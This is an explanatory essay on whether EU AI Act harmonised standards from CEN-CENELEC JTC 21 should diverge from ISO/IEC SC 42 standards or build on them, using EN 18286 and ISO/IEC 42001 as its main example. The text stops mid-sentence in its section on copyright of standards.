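# Should EU AI standards pursue a Brussels effect or align with ISO/IEC international standards?

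## How European AI standards are made and linked to ISO and IEC

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves much of its technical detail to European standards, which independent bodies write at the European Commission's request. The dispute is whether those bodies should write the standards in Europe first and hope other countries follow, or build on the standards of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies.

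The hope that other countries will follow rests on the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. The effect is de facto when firms voluntarily apply an EU rule worldwide, usually because making one version of a product costs less than making two. With a technical standard, this would happen if a company in Seoul or California ran its whole AI business on the European text. The effect is de jure when foreign governments copy the rule into their own law, as a regulator would by writing the standard, or a close copy, into national rules. The European Commission shares the ambition, writing in its public guidance that the AI Act's standards will "position the EU to set global benchmarks for trustworthy AI".

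### What a standard does under the AI Act

The Act places its main requirements on high-risk AI systems, which include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to have documented procedures for meeting the Act's requirements, known as a quality management system.

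These provisions are broad. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which engineers can't test until someone decides which metrics count, how to measure them and what evidence to keep. In EU product law, standards bodies have made such decisions since the 1980s. Legislators write the essential requirements, and technical committees write the specifications. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge say that this gives legislators expertise they lack and rules that are easier to update than a statute. They also warn that political and technical decisions are harder to separate than they seem. A committee that defines how to measure automated discrimination, for example, is making a political choice.

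Article 40 gives companies a reason to follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not comply. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another way to comply has to prove that its system meets the requirements.

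A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the request now in force, requires every harmonised standard to include an annex that maps its clauses to provisions of the AI Act and states which requirements it leaves out.

Providers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them in July 2026, and its second recital refers to delays in preparing standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

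### The two committees

The European texts come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN, the general European standards body, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies and committees. They set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee identifies and adopts international standards, including those still in progress, and produces its own texts to meet European needs and support EU law. The dispute is largely about the balance between adopting international standards and writing European ones.

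JTC 21's international counterpart is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, which ISO and IEC run jointly. *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's state quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development, compared with 18 and 35 for JTC 21. SC 42's standards include ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology and ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation.

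### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first standard to go the whole way from a request under the AI Act to citation.

The Commission made its request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. On 23 June 2025 it issued a second request, M/613, to match the Act's final wording. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes M/613 as an amendment, but legally it repealed and replaced M/593. M/613 covered the same ten areas and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and by October they were aiming for the last quarter of 2026.

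JTC 21's working group 2 was responsible for drafting. *Artificial intelligence*, the project record from the German standards body DIN, gives the start date as 3 December 2024, a year and a half after the first request. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers. They do not draft, but they can point out early when a text is departing from the Act.

The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The AI standards writer Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) that national members have twelve weeks at this stage to vote and comment. Liaison organisations can also comment. The draft lists members from 34 countries, so seven countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, also have a say in the standard.

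Approval normally requires a second, formal vote. Two weeks before the enquiry opened, CEN and CENELEC had agreed that the delayed AI standards could skip this vote if the enquiry result was positive. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* still records a formal approval stage for this standard, which closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July 2026 as the adoption date. The dates probably differ because formal ratification came after voting ended. Once the standard was ratified, every member had to adopt the text unchanged as a national standard.

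A standard approved by CEN and CENELEC has no effect under the Act until the Commission has checked the text against the law and cited it. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert lists the standard as in force from 14 October 2026. The citation came almost three and a half years after the first request and 22 months after the project started. The Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. Smith still describes the standard as intended to provide the presumption for Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity with that article.

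Work on the other nine areas was unfinished in July 2026, the date of the Luxembourg data sheet. The table matches the sheet's main drafts to the requested areas by title.

| Requested area | Article | JTC 21 text | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft for enquiry, May 2026 |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
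| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | 15(4) | No separate draft among those listed | Unfinished |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Cited October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

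The enquiry date for risk management comes from the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). That draft matters more than most because several other requirements depend on how a provider assesses risk. JTC 21 has published other documents, including a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, but these fall outside the ten areas.

### The Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements

JTC 21 can build on existing ISO and IEC work. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 governs cooperation between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced earlier arrangements from the 1990s, does the same for IEC and CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act* calls the two agreements an "organic link" between European and international standardisation. They are meant to prevent duplicate work, since the same national bodies, and often the same experts, take part at both levels.

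European and international standards bodies cooperate first by sharing their work programmes and drafts, and their committees can send representatives to each other's meetings. Under the Frankfurt Agreement, CENELEC also offers new projects to IEC before starting work on them alone.

CEN or CENELEC can adopt a finished international standard by putting the text to its members. If they approve it, it becomes a European standard with "EN" in front of its international number. JTC 21 has taken this route with SC 42's management standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* records that the 2023 text went to enquiry as a European standard on 20 November 2025.

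If the text does not exist yet, the two sides can develop it in parallel. They agree on which side leads, and that side's committee drafts the text. Both memberships then comment and vote on the same draft at the same time. ISO calls this stage the draft international standard (DIS), and IEC calls it the committee draft for vote (CDV). The lead committee deals with the comments from both sides, a parallel final vote follows, and a text that passes both votes becomes an international and a European standard at once. If it fails only on the European side, the international body can still publish it. In a 2026 ballot list from the Cypriot standards body, CYS, an amendment on testing electrical control equipment appears as a "Parallel Vote on CDV", while JTC 21's prEN 18288, on computer vision tasks, appears as an ordinary European enquiry.

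Each agreement pairs one international body with one European body, but SC 42 belongs to both ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 to both CEN and CENELEC. The committees have still been able to use both routes. ISO/IEC 42001 is an example of adoption. The draft on AI system logging, which Smith labels prEN ISO/IEC DIS 24970, is an example of parallel work, in which one text goes through the European and international procedures together.

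### Where the agreements fit badly

An agreement to avoid duplicate work depends on both sides needing the same document, as they usually do for a pipe fitting or a plug. JTC 21 needs standards that satisfy one particular law, the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's request, each standard must cover every element of the article it supports, avoid contradicting the Act's definitions, include objectively verifiable criteria where applicable, and reduce risks to the fundamental rights guaranteed by the EU Charter. National standards bodies in the United States, China or Japan have little reason to vote for a clause that serves only to match Article 12 of the Act, and some reason to vote against it if it would burden their own firms.

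The quality management standard is an example. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, and the European Commission accepts that it helps organisations to set up an AI management system. But the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new text. JTC 21 then sent its own draft to enquiry, followed three weeks later by the ISO/IEC one. The catalogue entry for the JTC 21 draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, links it to the AI Act, but the entry for the ISO/IEC draft has no such link. Europe may well end up with two AI management standards, only one of which has any effect under the Act.

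Timing causes further friction because a parallel draft has to wait for both procedures. Smith noted in 2025 that the "home-grown" quality management draft had overtaken the joint logging draft, which had reached consensus but was still weeks away from its ballot. By July 2026, JTC 21 was also developing its own logging draft alongside SC 42's. The agreements are supposed to prevent such duplication, though the two texts may turn out to serve different purposes.

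The Commission also has far less power over SC 42 than over CEN and CENELEC. Hennessy and Mügge distinguish bodies whose authority a government grants and can take back from bodies that owe it nothing and that it can only persuade or reward. CEN and CENELEC are closer to the first kind, because EU law recognises them and the Commission can decline to cite the standards they produce. SC 42 is closer to the second, and the Commission influences it mostly through people and money. StandICT.eu, the EU initiative that supports European experts in international standards bodies, has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 experts.

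The Act leaves open how closely JTC 21 should follow international standards. Under Article 40(3), as the European Commission restates it in the request, CEN and CENELEC should help strengthen global cooperation on standardisation and take account of existing international AI standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". The request allows a harmonised standard to be based wholly or partly on an ISO or IEC text, but only if that text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and obligations. The preference for international work is clearer for terminology, where JTC 21 should build on international terms as much as possible, provided that they fit the Act.

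Article 40(3) puts international standards first if they meet a condition, and the dispute is over how often they do. Supporters of alignment with ISO and IEC can read the article as a preference for international standards with an exception, while those who want European texts first can read it as a test that SC 42's documents will often fail, since they weren't written for any particular law.

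## The case for writing AI standards in Europe first

The political case starts from the legal weight of harmonised standards. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal counts as part of EU law for purposes of interpretation. The European Commission's *An EU Strategy on Standardisation* (2022) cites that ruling as a reason to ensure that European standards promote EU interests and values. On this view, Europeans should have the last word on a standard that defines fair treatment in hiring software, because it is more like a law than a plug specification.

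### The 2022 Strategy

The Commission published the Strategy in February 2022, ten months after it proposed the AI Act. One motive was first-mover advantage, because companies that already build to a standard when it becomes the norm have a head start over those that must redesign. The Commission complained that Europe often loses this advantage in new technologies because its standards arrive late, while private consortia, often led by non-European firms, work faster. For sustainable product design, it proposed writing standards for the European market and then promoting them worldwide, as some Europeans want to do for AI. In AI management, though, ISO and IEC had a standard three years before EN 18286.

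A second motive was technological sovereignty, roughly Europe's ability to develop and use key technologies without depending on others. The Commission feared that EU policies would fall short if other regions set the standards that go with them. In *New approach to enable global leadership of EU standards* (2022), the Commission's press release for the Strategy, Commissioner Thierry Breton tied sovereignty to Europe's "ability to be a global standard-setter".

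The argument from values applies most directly to AI. Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president, said in the same press release that data protection in AI relies on standards, which must fit democratic values. According to the Strategy, other regions were leading international committees in sensitive areas such as facial recognition, and promoting solutions "often incompatible with the EU's values, policies and regulatory framework".

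China is the obvious candidate for one of these regions, and its growing role in ISO is a common reason for wanting European control. But in the Strategy, the European Commission wrote of unnamed actors with a "much more assertive approach" and named China only as a country with which to continue a dialogue. It didn't count the committee secretariats each country holds, a common measure of influence because a secretariat runs its committee's work. The Strategy is good evidence that the Commission felt Europe was losing influence, but not of how much China had gained.

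There is a little evidence about who drafts international AI standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reproduces JTC 21's internal dashboard for August 2024, which lists the employers and countries of the editors of several ISO/IEC texts that JTC 21 was following. All of these editors worked in Europe, and IBM or Microsoft employed the editors of three texts. Editors can't outvote national delegations, and the texts JTC 21 follows may have more European editors than most, so this is weak evidence about power in SC 42 as a whole. Still, anyone worried about foreign influence on AI standards should probably look at American companies as well as China.

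The Strategy also leaves open where Europe should write its standards. Much of it is about increasing Europe's influence in ISO and IEC, for example by coordinating national positions. Someone who shares all of the Commission's motives could still prefer to write AI standards in SC 42, if Europeans had enough influence there and the other members would accept what EU law requires.

### Regulation (EU) 2022/2480

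Alongside the Strategy, the Commission proposed to change who decides on the standards it requests. The proposal became law ten months later as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022). It reserves three decisions for representatives of national standards bodies:

- whether to accept or refuse a Commission request;
- whether to start the new projects needed to fulfil it;
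- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

The Commission can send requests only to organisations that follow this rule, which has applied since 9 July 2023.

The main target was ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, where companies vote directly. The European Commission objected in the Strategy that some multinationals had acquired more votes there than the bodies representing all stakeholders.

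The change was smaller at CEN and CENELEC, because their members were already national bodies. CEN-CENELEC (2023) explained that only members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, would now take the three decisions. Of the 34 countries listed on the draft of EN 18286, five are outside the EEA: the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia. Their standards bodies can still take part, but they can't block a requested standard that the EEA members support. The Commission sent its AI requests to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, so for AI standards the Regulation mainly affects those five countries.

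The rule could deprive Europe of expertise. Many engineers who know the newest AI systems work for companies based outside the EU, and a company without a vote has less reason to lend its staff to a committee. The European Commission replied that the system would stay open and inclusive, and that it wanted only to prevent undue outside influence on decisions. The European Parliament and Council also wrote that the wider group of stakeholders should keep its role in preparing standards.

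This reply is more convincing for JTC 21 than for ETSI, because company experts reached JTC 21 through national bodies before the Regulation and still can. But this also limits what the Regulation achieves. A multinational with offices in several member states can seek a place in several national delegations and influence a text long before the vote. The Commission did not fully trust national bodies either, and the Strategy included a peer review to make them more open to civil society and small firms.

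### Where ISO and IEC texts fall short of the Act

The technical argument for writing standards in Europe first is that ISO and IEC texts leave out things the AI Act requires. This argument does not depend on other countries copying European standards. Most of the evidence comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, which has compared the ISO and IEC texts with the Act several times.

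In its 2021 landscape report, *AI Watch*, the JRC identified existing standards relevant to the proposed Act and mapped them onto its requirements, first broadly and then in depth. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) then examined the standards JTC 21 was considering. It found that the international ones already covered part of the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 had planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. Its recommendations to the committee included using other existing standards and widening the scope of future European ones.

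The most important finding, from the JRC's 2024 brief on the final law, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose hiring software ranks older applicants too low. A company concerned with its own objectives would consider lawsuits, lost clients and bad hires, and might conclude that the bias costs it little. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants matters even if the company loses nothing.

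The JRC found other mismatches. International texts often cover how an organisation runs, but the Act regulates a product throughout its life. Some texts contain only guidance, which can't support a presumption of conformity. Existing international standards also didn't address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. SC 42 has since begun to fill that gap, and the July 2026 list from Portail Qualité includes its drafts on the risks and output quality of generative AI.

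The JRC is part of the European Commission, which proposed the Act and decides which standards to cite, so its analyses aren't an outside check. On risk, however, its description fits the published scope of CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition of ISO and IEC's guidance on AI risk, which is meant to help organisations manage AI-related risk and build risk management into their activities.

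### What JTC 21 adopted, shared and wrote itself

According to the dashboard ETUC published, JTC 21 prefers international work because it limits divergence and saves time, but writes its own texts where that is necessary or more efficient. The table compares the JRC's 2024 assessment with the committee's main choices on the August 2024 dashboard.

| Requested area | Fit of ISO/IEC work with the Act | JTC 21's main choice |
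|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Very different aims and definitions | Own standard; ISO/IEC 23894 adopted as guidance |
| Data | Several aspects missing, including links to risks for people | Own standards on datasets and bias; ISO/IEC data standards adopted or planned for adoption |
| Logging | No specific text assessed | Joint standard, ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | Possibly a solid foundation | Joint taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792; own trustworthiness framework |
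| Human oversight | No specific text assessed | Own trustworthiness framework |
| Accuracy | Work under way for some types of system | Joint standard for language systems; own proposal for computer vision |
| Robustness | Some techniques covered | ISO/IEC 24029 series |
| Cybersecurity | General controls useful; AI-specific threats covered mostly by guidance | Own standard |
| Quality management | ISO/IEC 42001 not aligned, but some clauses useful | Own standard |
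| Conformity assessment | Generic principles useful | Own framework |

The texts JTC 21 had adopted mostly covered terminology, background and general guidance. ISO led the confirmed joint projects. The committee declined to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly, which ETUC attributes to "the specificities of the European context".

Counting the ISO/IEC standards that Europe has adopted would overstate how much it relies on them. CEN and CENELEC published the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2024, but that standard is guidance, which can't give a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 still had to write its own risk management standard. The JRC expected a few standards, mostly developed in Europe, to contain the bulk of the general requirements and refer to other documents for detail.

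JTC 21 also wrote some texts itself because of timing rather than European values. It turned down joint work on reports about data governance and sustainable AI because its own drafts were already too far along. It expected SC 42 to pick up the sustainability material later.

A project on AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices, moved in the opposite direction, from JTC 21 to ISO and IEC. SC 42 agreed to develop it jointly with JTC 21, with one editor from Europe and one from India, but the move required a new proposal without the European references.

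### One company under EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

Quality management allows the closest comparison because its European and international standards are both finished. One example is a company that sells hiring software to employers in the EU.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets up a system for managing AI across its organisation. It selects controls (safeguards and procedures) from a list in the standard. An outside body can then certify the system.

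Under EN 18286, the company starts from the law. The steps described here come from the October 2025 enquiry draft, available from iTeh Standards, and the final wording may differ. The company first decides which AI systems its quality management system covers, then identifies the legal requirements for those systems and keeps them under review. Next, it writes a compliance strategy covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, data management, monitoring after sale and the handling of serious incidents.

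The company must meet each of those requirements, but it can choose one or more ways to do so: a cited harmonised standard, common specifications (technical requirements that the Commission adopts), another standard or its own technical solution. Smith, whom the dashboard lists as the standard's editor, says a harmonised standard may not leave the provider to make arbitrary decisions, such as selecting from the list of controls in ISO/IEC 42001.

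The draft also changes the definition of quality in ISO 9000, ISO's vocabulary for quality management, to mean meeting regulatory requirements. Customer expectations, which count under ISO 9001, are no longer part of it. A tool that ranks job applicants and unlawfully screens out older ones therefore fails the draft's definition of quality, even if employers love it.

In the draft, harm includes interference with fundamental rights. To judge how severe a harm is, the company considers how many people the system affects, whether they are children or others at particular risk, and whether the damage is reversible. A note suggests consulting affected people, or groups that represent them, to check whether safeguards work.

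The draft still overlaps a lot with international standards. Annexes match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, and Smith says that it includes notes for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001. Many of its general definitions come from ISO's template for management standards, and its machine-learning terms come from ISO/IEC 22989. Even some of its safety definitions are international, including those of a hazard ("potential source of harm"), from ISO/IEC Guide 51, and risk control, from ISO/IEC Guide 63. ISO and IEC can clearly write about harm, so SC 42 could in principle write a product-safety standard for AI if its members wanted one.

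### A supplement or a separate standard

Europe needed extra requirements because ISO/IEC 42001 has gaps, but it did not necessarily need a separate standard. CEN and CENELEC could have adopted the international text with a European supplement or with modifications. JTC 21 was considering the second option for ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the auditors of AI management systems. A company in Seoul that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 could then have seen exactly which requirements the EU had added.

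The JRC left open the option of a new quality management standard that would refer to the useful clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21's enquiry draft is more independent than that. It has no normative references, so it doesn't make any part of another standard binding, and the annex that matches it to ISO/IEC 42001 is for information only.

A self-contained European standard would avoid several problems with supplementing ISO/IEC 42001. If the base standard defines "quality" and "risk" differently, a supplement has to override those definitions wherever the terms appear. It would also have to remove the company's freedom to select controls, which means changing the base text rather than adding to it. If ISO and IEC later revised their standard for reasons unrelated to the Act, Europe would have to check the combination again. A company new to ISO/IEC 42001 would also have to follow two documents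 instead of one.

The JRC's findings therefore support European requirements in most areas but separate standards in only some. The case for a separate text is strongest in risk management, because the concept of risk differs. It is weaker in quality management, where the two standards overlap considerably. For transparency, a supplement looks like the better choice. The JRC thought the ISO/IEC taxonomy, which classifies the information to disclose about an AI system, could be the foundation if it covered everything in the Act, including risks to individuals and society. European standard-setters could then focus on what providers must disclose and in what form.

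## The case for building on ISO/IEC standards

ISO and IEC standards appeal to exporters mainly because one round of compliance work can serve several markets. A maker of hiring software with customers in Germany, South Korea and Canada could run one set of tests, keep one set of records and pay for one audit if all three countries accept the same standard.

*In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, a paper by Bauer, Erixon and colleagues from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, uses telecoms to argue for global standards. Because 5G standards are global, a manufacturer can sell the same phone in every country. The larger market then lets firms specialise, as Nokia and Ericsson did when they concentrated on technology for other businesses.

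The comparison with AI is limited, because a phone that doesn't follow the network's protocol can't connect, while hiring software still works if its maker manages risk differently from a competitor in Seoul. Shared standards would still save AI companies money on duplicate tests, paperwork and audits, which probably matters most to small exporters. Bauer and colleagues also show that European makers of ICT equipment trade more, relative to turnover, than other manufacturers. That is only a correlation, and electronics might cross borders more than most goods regardless of standards.

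The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns that countries and regions are developing divergent AI laws, and even divergent standards. It calls for international, market-driven standards that can support many kinds of government oversight. If such standards work, governments could share methods for testing and documentation without first agreeing on what to regulate.

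It is unclear how much harm fragmentation would do. *The risk of fragmentation for international standards* (Bertuzzi, 2022) reports a suggestion by Santiago Tenorio, a Vodafone network director, that fragmentation could delay technological advances by five to ten years. He was talking about technical standards in general and gave no calculation.

International committees can also draw on more experts. Bauer and colleagues argue that firms are more likely to adopt standards they helped to write, and that firms with less say in Europe may write their own or follow another country's. The Commission's example of undue foreign influence is thin evidence of a general problem. ETSI refused a request to include Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, in smartphones, and the Commission pointed to the many non-European companies on the committee. ETSI's director-general told Bertuzzi that the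 reasons were scope and timing, and that this was the only request ETSI had refused in over 30 years.

American stakeholders told Bertuzzi that Europe should join them in a common front against China's growing influence, based on shared values. Together the two would carry weight. In 3GPP, which develops mobile phone standards, Bauer and colleagues count 28% of members in 2022 from the EU, 21% from the United States and 15% from China. But ISO and IEC committees vote by country, not by company, and China is a member of both, so a common front could still lose arguments inside SC 42.

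### Standards as a way to coordinate rivals

In *Standards for AI Governance*, written at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, Cihon (2019) worries that governments competing to attract AI companies will each have a reason to regulate less. There is no world government to stop them, but international standards bodies already exist and have experience getting rivals to agree on rules and spreading those rules.

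Cihon thinks such standards can make AI safer, for example by requiring that systems fail safely, and can also build trust. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about its practices without publishing its research, and countries that have agreed on definitions and measurements can go on to stronger agreements. Cihon cites as a precedent the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol. Common standards would also make AI development more efficient. Cihon accepts that this might speed up a dangerous race, but thinks safety standards and greater trust could offset this.

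The standards would be formally voluntary, but treaties, national laws, public procurement and customer pressure can all give them force. Cihon notes that international bodies have spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries this way.

The argument depends on conditions that did not hold in 2019. Cihon found that ISO's AI work was mostly about market efficiency, that leading AI laboratories were absent from it, and that market forces would not get companies to adopt standards for fundamental research. Cihon's point about market efficiency resembles the JRC's later finding that ISO/IEC texts tend to protect the organisation using AI. The argument therefore supports building on standards that SC 42 could write more strongly than on those it had already written.

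Cihon also suggests that some standards may benefit from independent development before an international body takes them over. Europe could draft its own texts first and then offer them to SC 42. But a text that stayed European would lack the participation of rival powers, which Cihon values most. Both the United States and China had already named international AI standards a priority.

### What American critics object to

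Most American complaints concern European standards in general. The office of the US Trade Representative published its latest National Trade Estimate, a yearly list of foreign trade barriers, on 31 March (USTR, 2026). In earlier editions, the office objected that Europe's system disadvantages products that follow international standards instead of European ones, and that the EU encourages other governments to copy its approach.

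JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026) found that the 2026 edition kept the concerns of previous years. The new and expanded topics it lists include value added tax, drug prices and rules for digital platforms, but not AI standards. The older complaint could extend to JTC 21's work, because following ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company no presumption of conformity.

In their joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States promised more technical cooperation between standards organisations based in their territories to develop standards for the transatlantic market, though the passage does not mention AI. Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US Trade Representative said the EU still had to deal with the non-tariff barriers identified in that deal.

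Rob Strayer, executive vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, told Bertuzzi that the EU's 2022 Strategy was at odds with its WTO commitments, because the EU must base its standards on "truly international standards". He was criticising the whole Strategy, a year before the Commission first requested AI standards.

American critics who call for international standards may have bodies other than ISO and IEC in mind. The US government has long argued that other bodies can also write international standards if their procedures are open and follow principles agreed at the WTO. One candidate is IEEE, a US-based engineering association that also works on AI standards. Adopting every SC 42 text might therefore still not satisfy the US government that JTC 21 had done enough to align with international standards.

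### The argument from trade law

Strayer's objection rests on the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). Article 2.4 covers technical regulations, which products must follow by law. Governments must use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for these regulations when the standards exist or are nearly finished. Annex 3, a code of practice for bodies that write voluntary standards, contains almost the same duty, and CEN and CENELEC have accepted the code. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) presents the European system as reflecting these commitments, which the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements reinforce.

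Both duties let governments and standards bodies depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate, and Annex 3 gives "an insufficient level of protection" as an example. If a risk management standard protects the employer that uses hiring software but not the applicants the software rejects, the EU can use this exception to argue that the standard is ineffective for the AI Act's purpose. The JRC's gap analyses would be the EU's main evidence.

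A country complaining to the WTO would also carry the burden of proof. When Peru challenged an EU rule on which fish could be sold as sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2002 that Peru had to show that the international standard was effective and appropriate. Peru met that burden and won, but it would be harder to meet for AI because fundamental rights are more contestable than fish labelling.

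The words "relevant parts" limit the exception, so a gap in one ISO/IEC standard does not excuse Europe from using its sound clauses or SC 42's terminology. Trade law therefore favours adapting an international text over replacing it, wherever adaptation would protect people equally well. This argument applies more strongly to Europe's quality management standard, which overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001, than to its risk management standard.

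A WTO case would be hard to predict for two reasons. First, harmonised standards are voluntary, which suggests that Annex 3 applies, but the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law, so a complainant might try to invoke Article 2.4 as well. Second, the TBT Agreement covers goods but not services, so it is easier to apply to a medical device that contains AI than to hiring software that a customer uses over the internet.

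### Industry, national standards bodies and the UK

Orgalim, an association that represents Europe's technology industries and whose members include many machinery exporters, supports alignment in *From delay to delivery* (2025). It argues that shared standards simplify product design and remove trade barriers, and that international texts usually reflect the state of the art. It also expects that if Europe decoupled from ISO and IEC, experts would shift their attention to the global committees, leaving the European ones weaker.

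Orgalim accepts that "international first" may not always work for harmonised standards, but it complains that legal requirements now make international texts extremely hard to use even when they would be suitable. Like the Commission, it also wants Europeans to coordinate better inside ISO and IEC.

Orgalim says the vast majority of harmonised standards start from an existing or draft standard, very often an international one. Yet it also says the EU has no proper system for tracking where harmonised standards originate or how closely they match international ones, and it wants publicly funded research on this. The first claim is plausible for machinery, where standards have accumulated for decades, but it is a poor guide to AI, where JTC 21 has written most of its main requirements itself.

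Orgalim proposes that when a harmonised standard is late, companies could rely on a list of suitable European or international standards in the meantime. The technical committee would draw up the list, and a group of national market surveillance authorities would endorse it. ISO/IEC 42001 would be an obvious candidate for AI, but the authorities would first have to decide whether its gaps were acceptable.

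European Parliament Research reports that BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, wants the Commission to check draft laws and standardisation requests early, partly to stop legislators from delegating political issues to standards committees. This is a reasonable answer to the argument that AI standards are too political for ISO and IEC to write. If the EU itself decided how much bias in hiring software is acceptable, an international committee could write the method for measuring it. But the AI Act is already law, and it leaves many such decisions open.

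National standards bodies are in a more mixed position. Their committee, JTC 21, prefers international work where it fits. They also sell both European and international standards, so they have a financial interest in keeping the two systems connected and in protecting copyright.

The UK shows what divergence would mean for a country tied to both systems. Its national body, BSI, remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. As a member outside the EEA, BSI can help draft a standard requested by the European Commission but cannot vote on adopting it. It must still publish EN 18286 as a British standard, even though the text is mainly meant to help companies comply with a law that does not apply in Great Britain.

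British product law is more flexible because the government can designate standards from ISO and IEC as well as from European bodies. Products that follow a designated standard are presumed to conform to British rules. In its 2023 white paper on AI, the government chose to rely on existing regulators instead of copying the AI Act. A British company that exports hiring software to the EU would still have to comply with the Act there, so a shared ISO/IEC base would save it work. A standard full of references to EU law is much less useful to British companies that sell only at home.

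### Free access and ISO/IEC copyright

Copyright is the main practical obstacle to alignment. ISO and IEC sell their standards, but the EU's highest court has ruled that the public has a right of access to harmonised standards.

The dispute began in 2018, when two NGOs, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four CEN standards that support EU rules on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing CEN's commercial interest in its copyright, according to the law article *Is it really all about the money*. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore required the Commission to disclose the four standards.

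The ruling left copyright in place. In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question*, CEN, CENELEC and their national members welcomed the Court's decision not to follow its Advocate General, who had proposed denying copyright to harmonised standards altogether. They added that copyright may still limit how people reproduce or use a standard they obtain. The applicants' lawyers, however, predicted that the ruling would require "a full reset" of European standardisation (Euronews, 2024).

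The European Commission (2025) explained in a decision on a later request that people who request standards can obtain them after logging in to an EU account. The request included EN ISO 14020, the European edition of an ISO standard on environmental labels, but the Commission held only the English cover and foreword.

Free access to a European edition threatens ISO and IEC because its text is largely the same as the one they sell worldwide. A company in Brazil could read the European copy instead of buying the original. In September 2024 the Commission decided to grant access to some ISO and IEC standards, and that December the two bodies asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) sets out their arguments in Case T-631/24:

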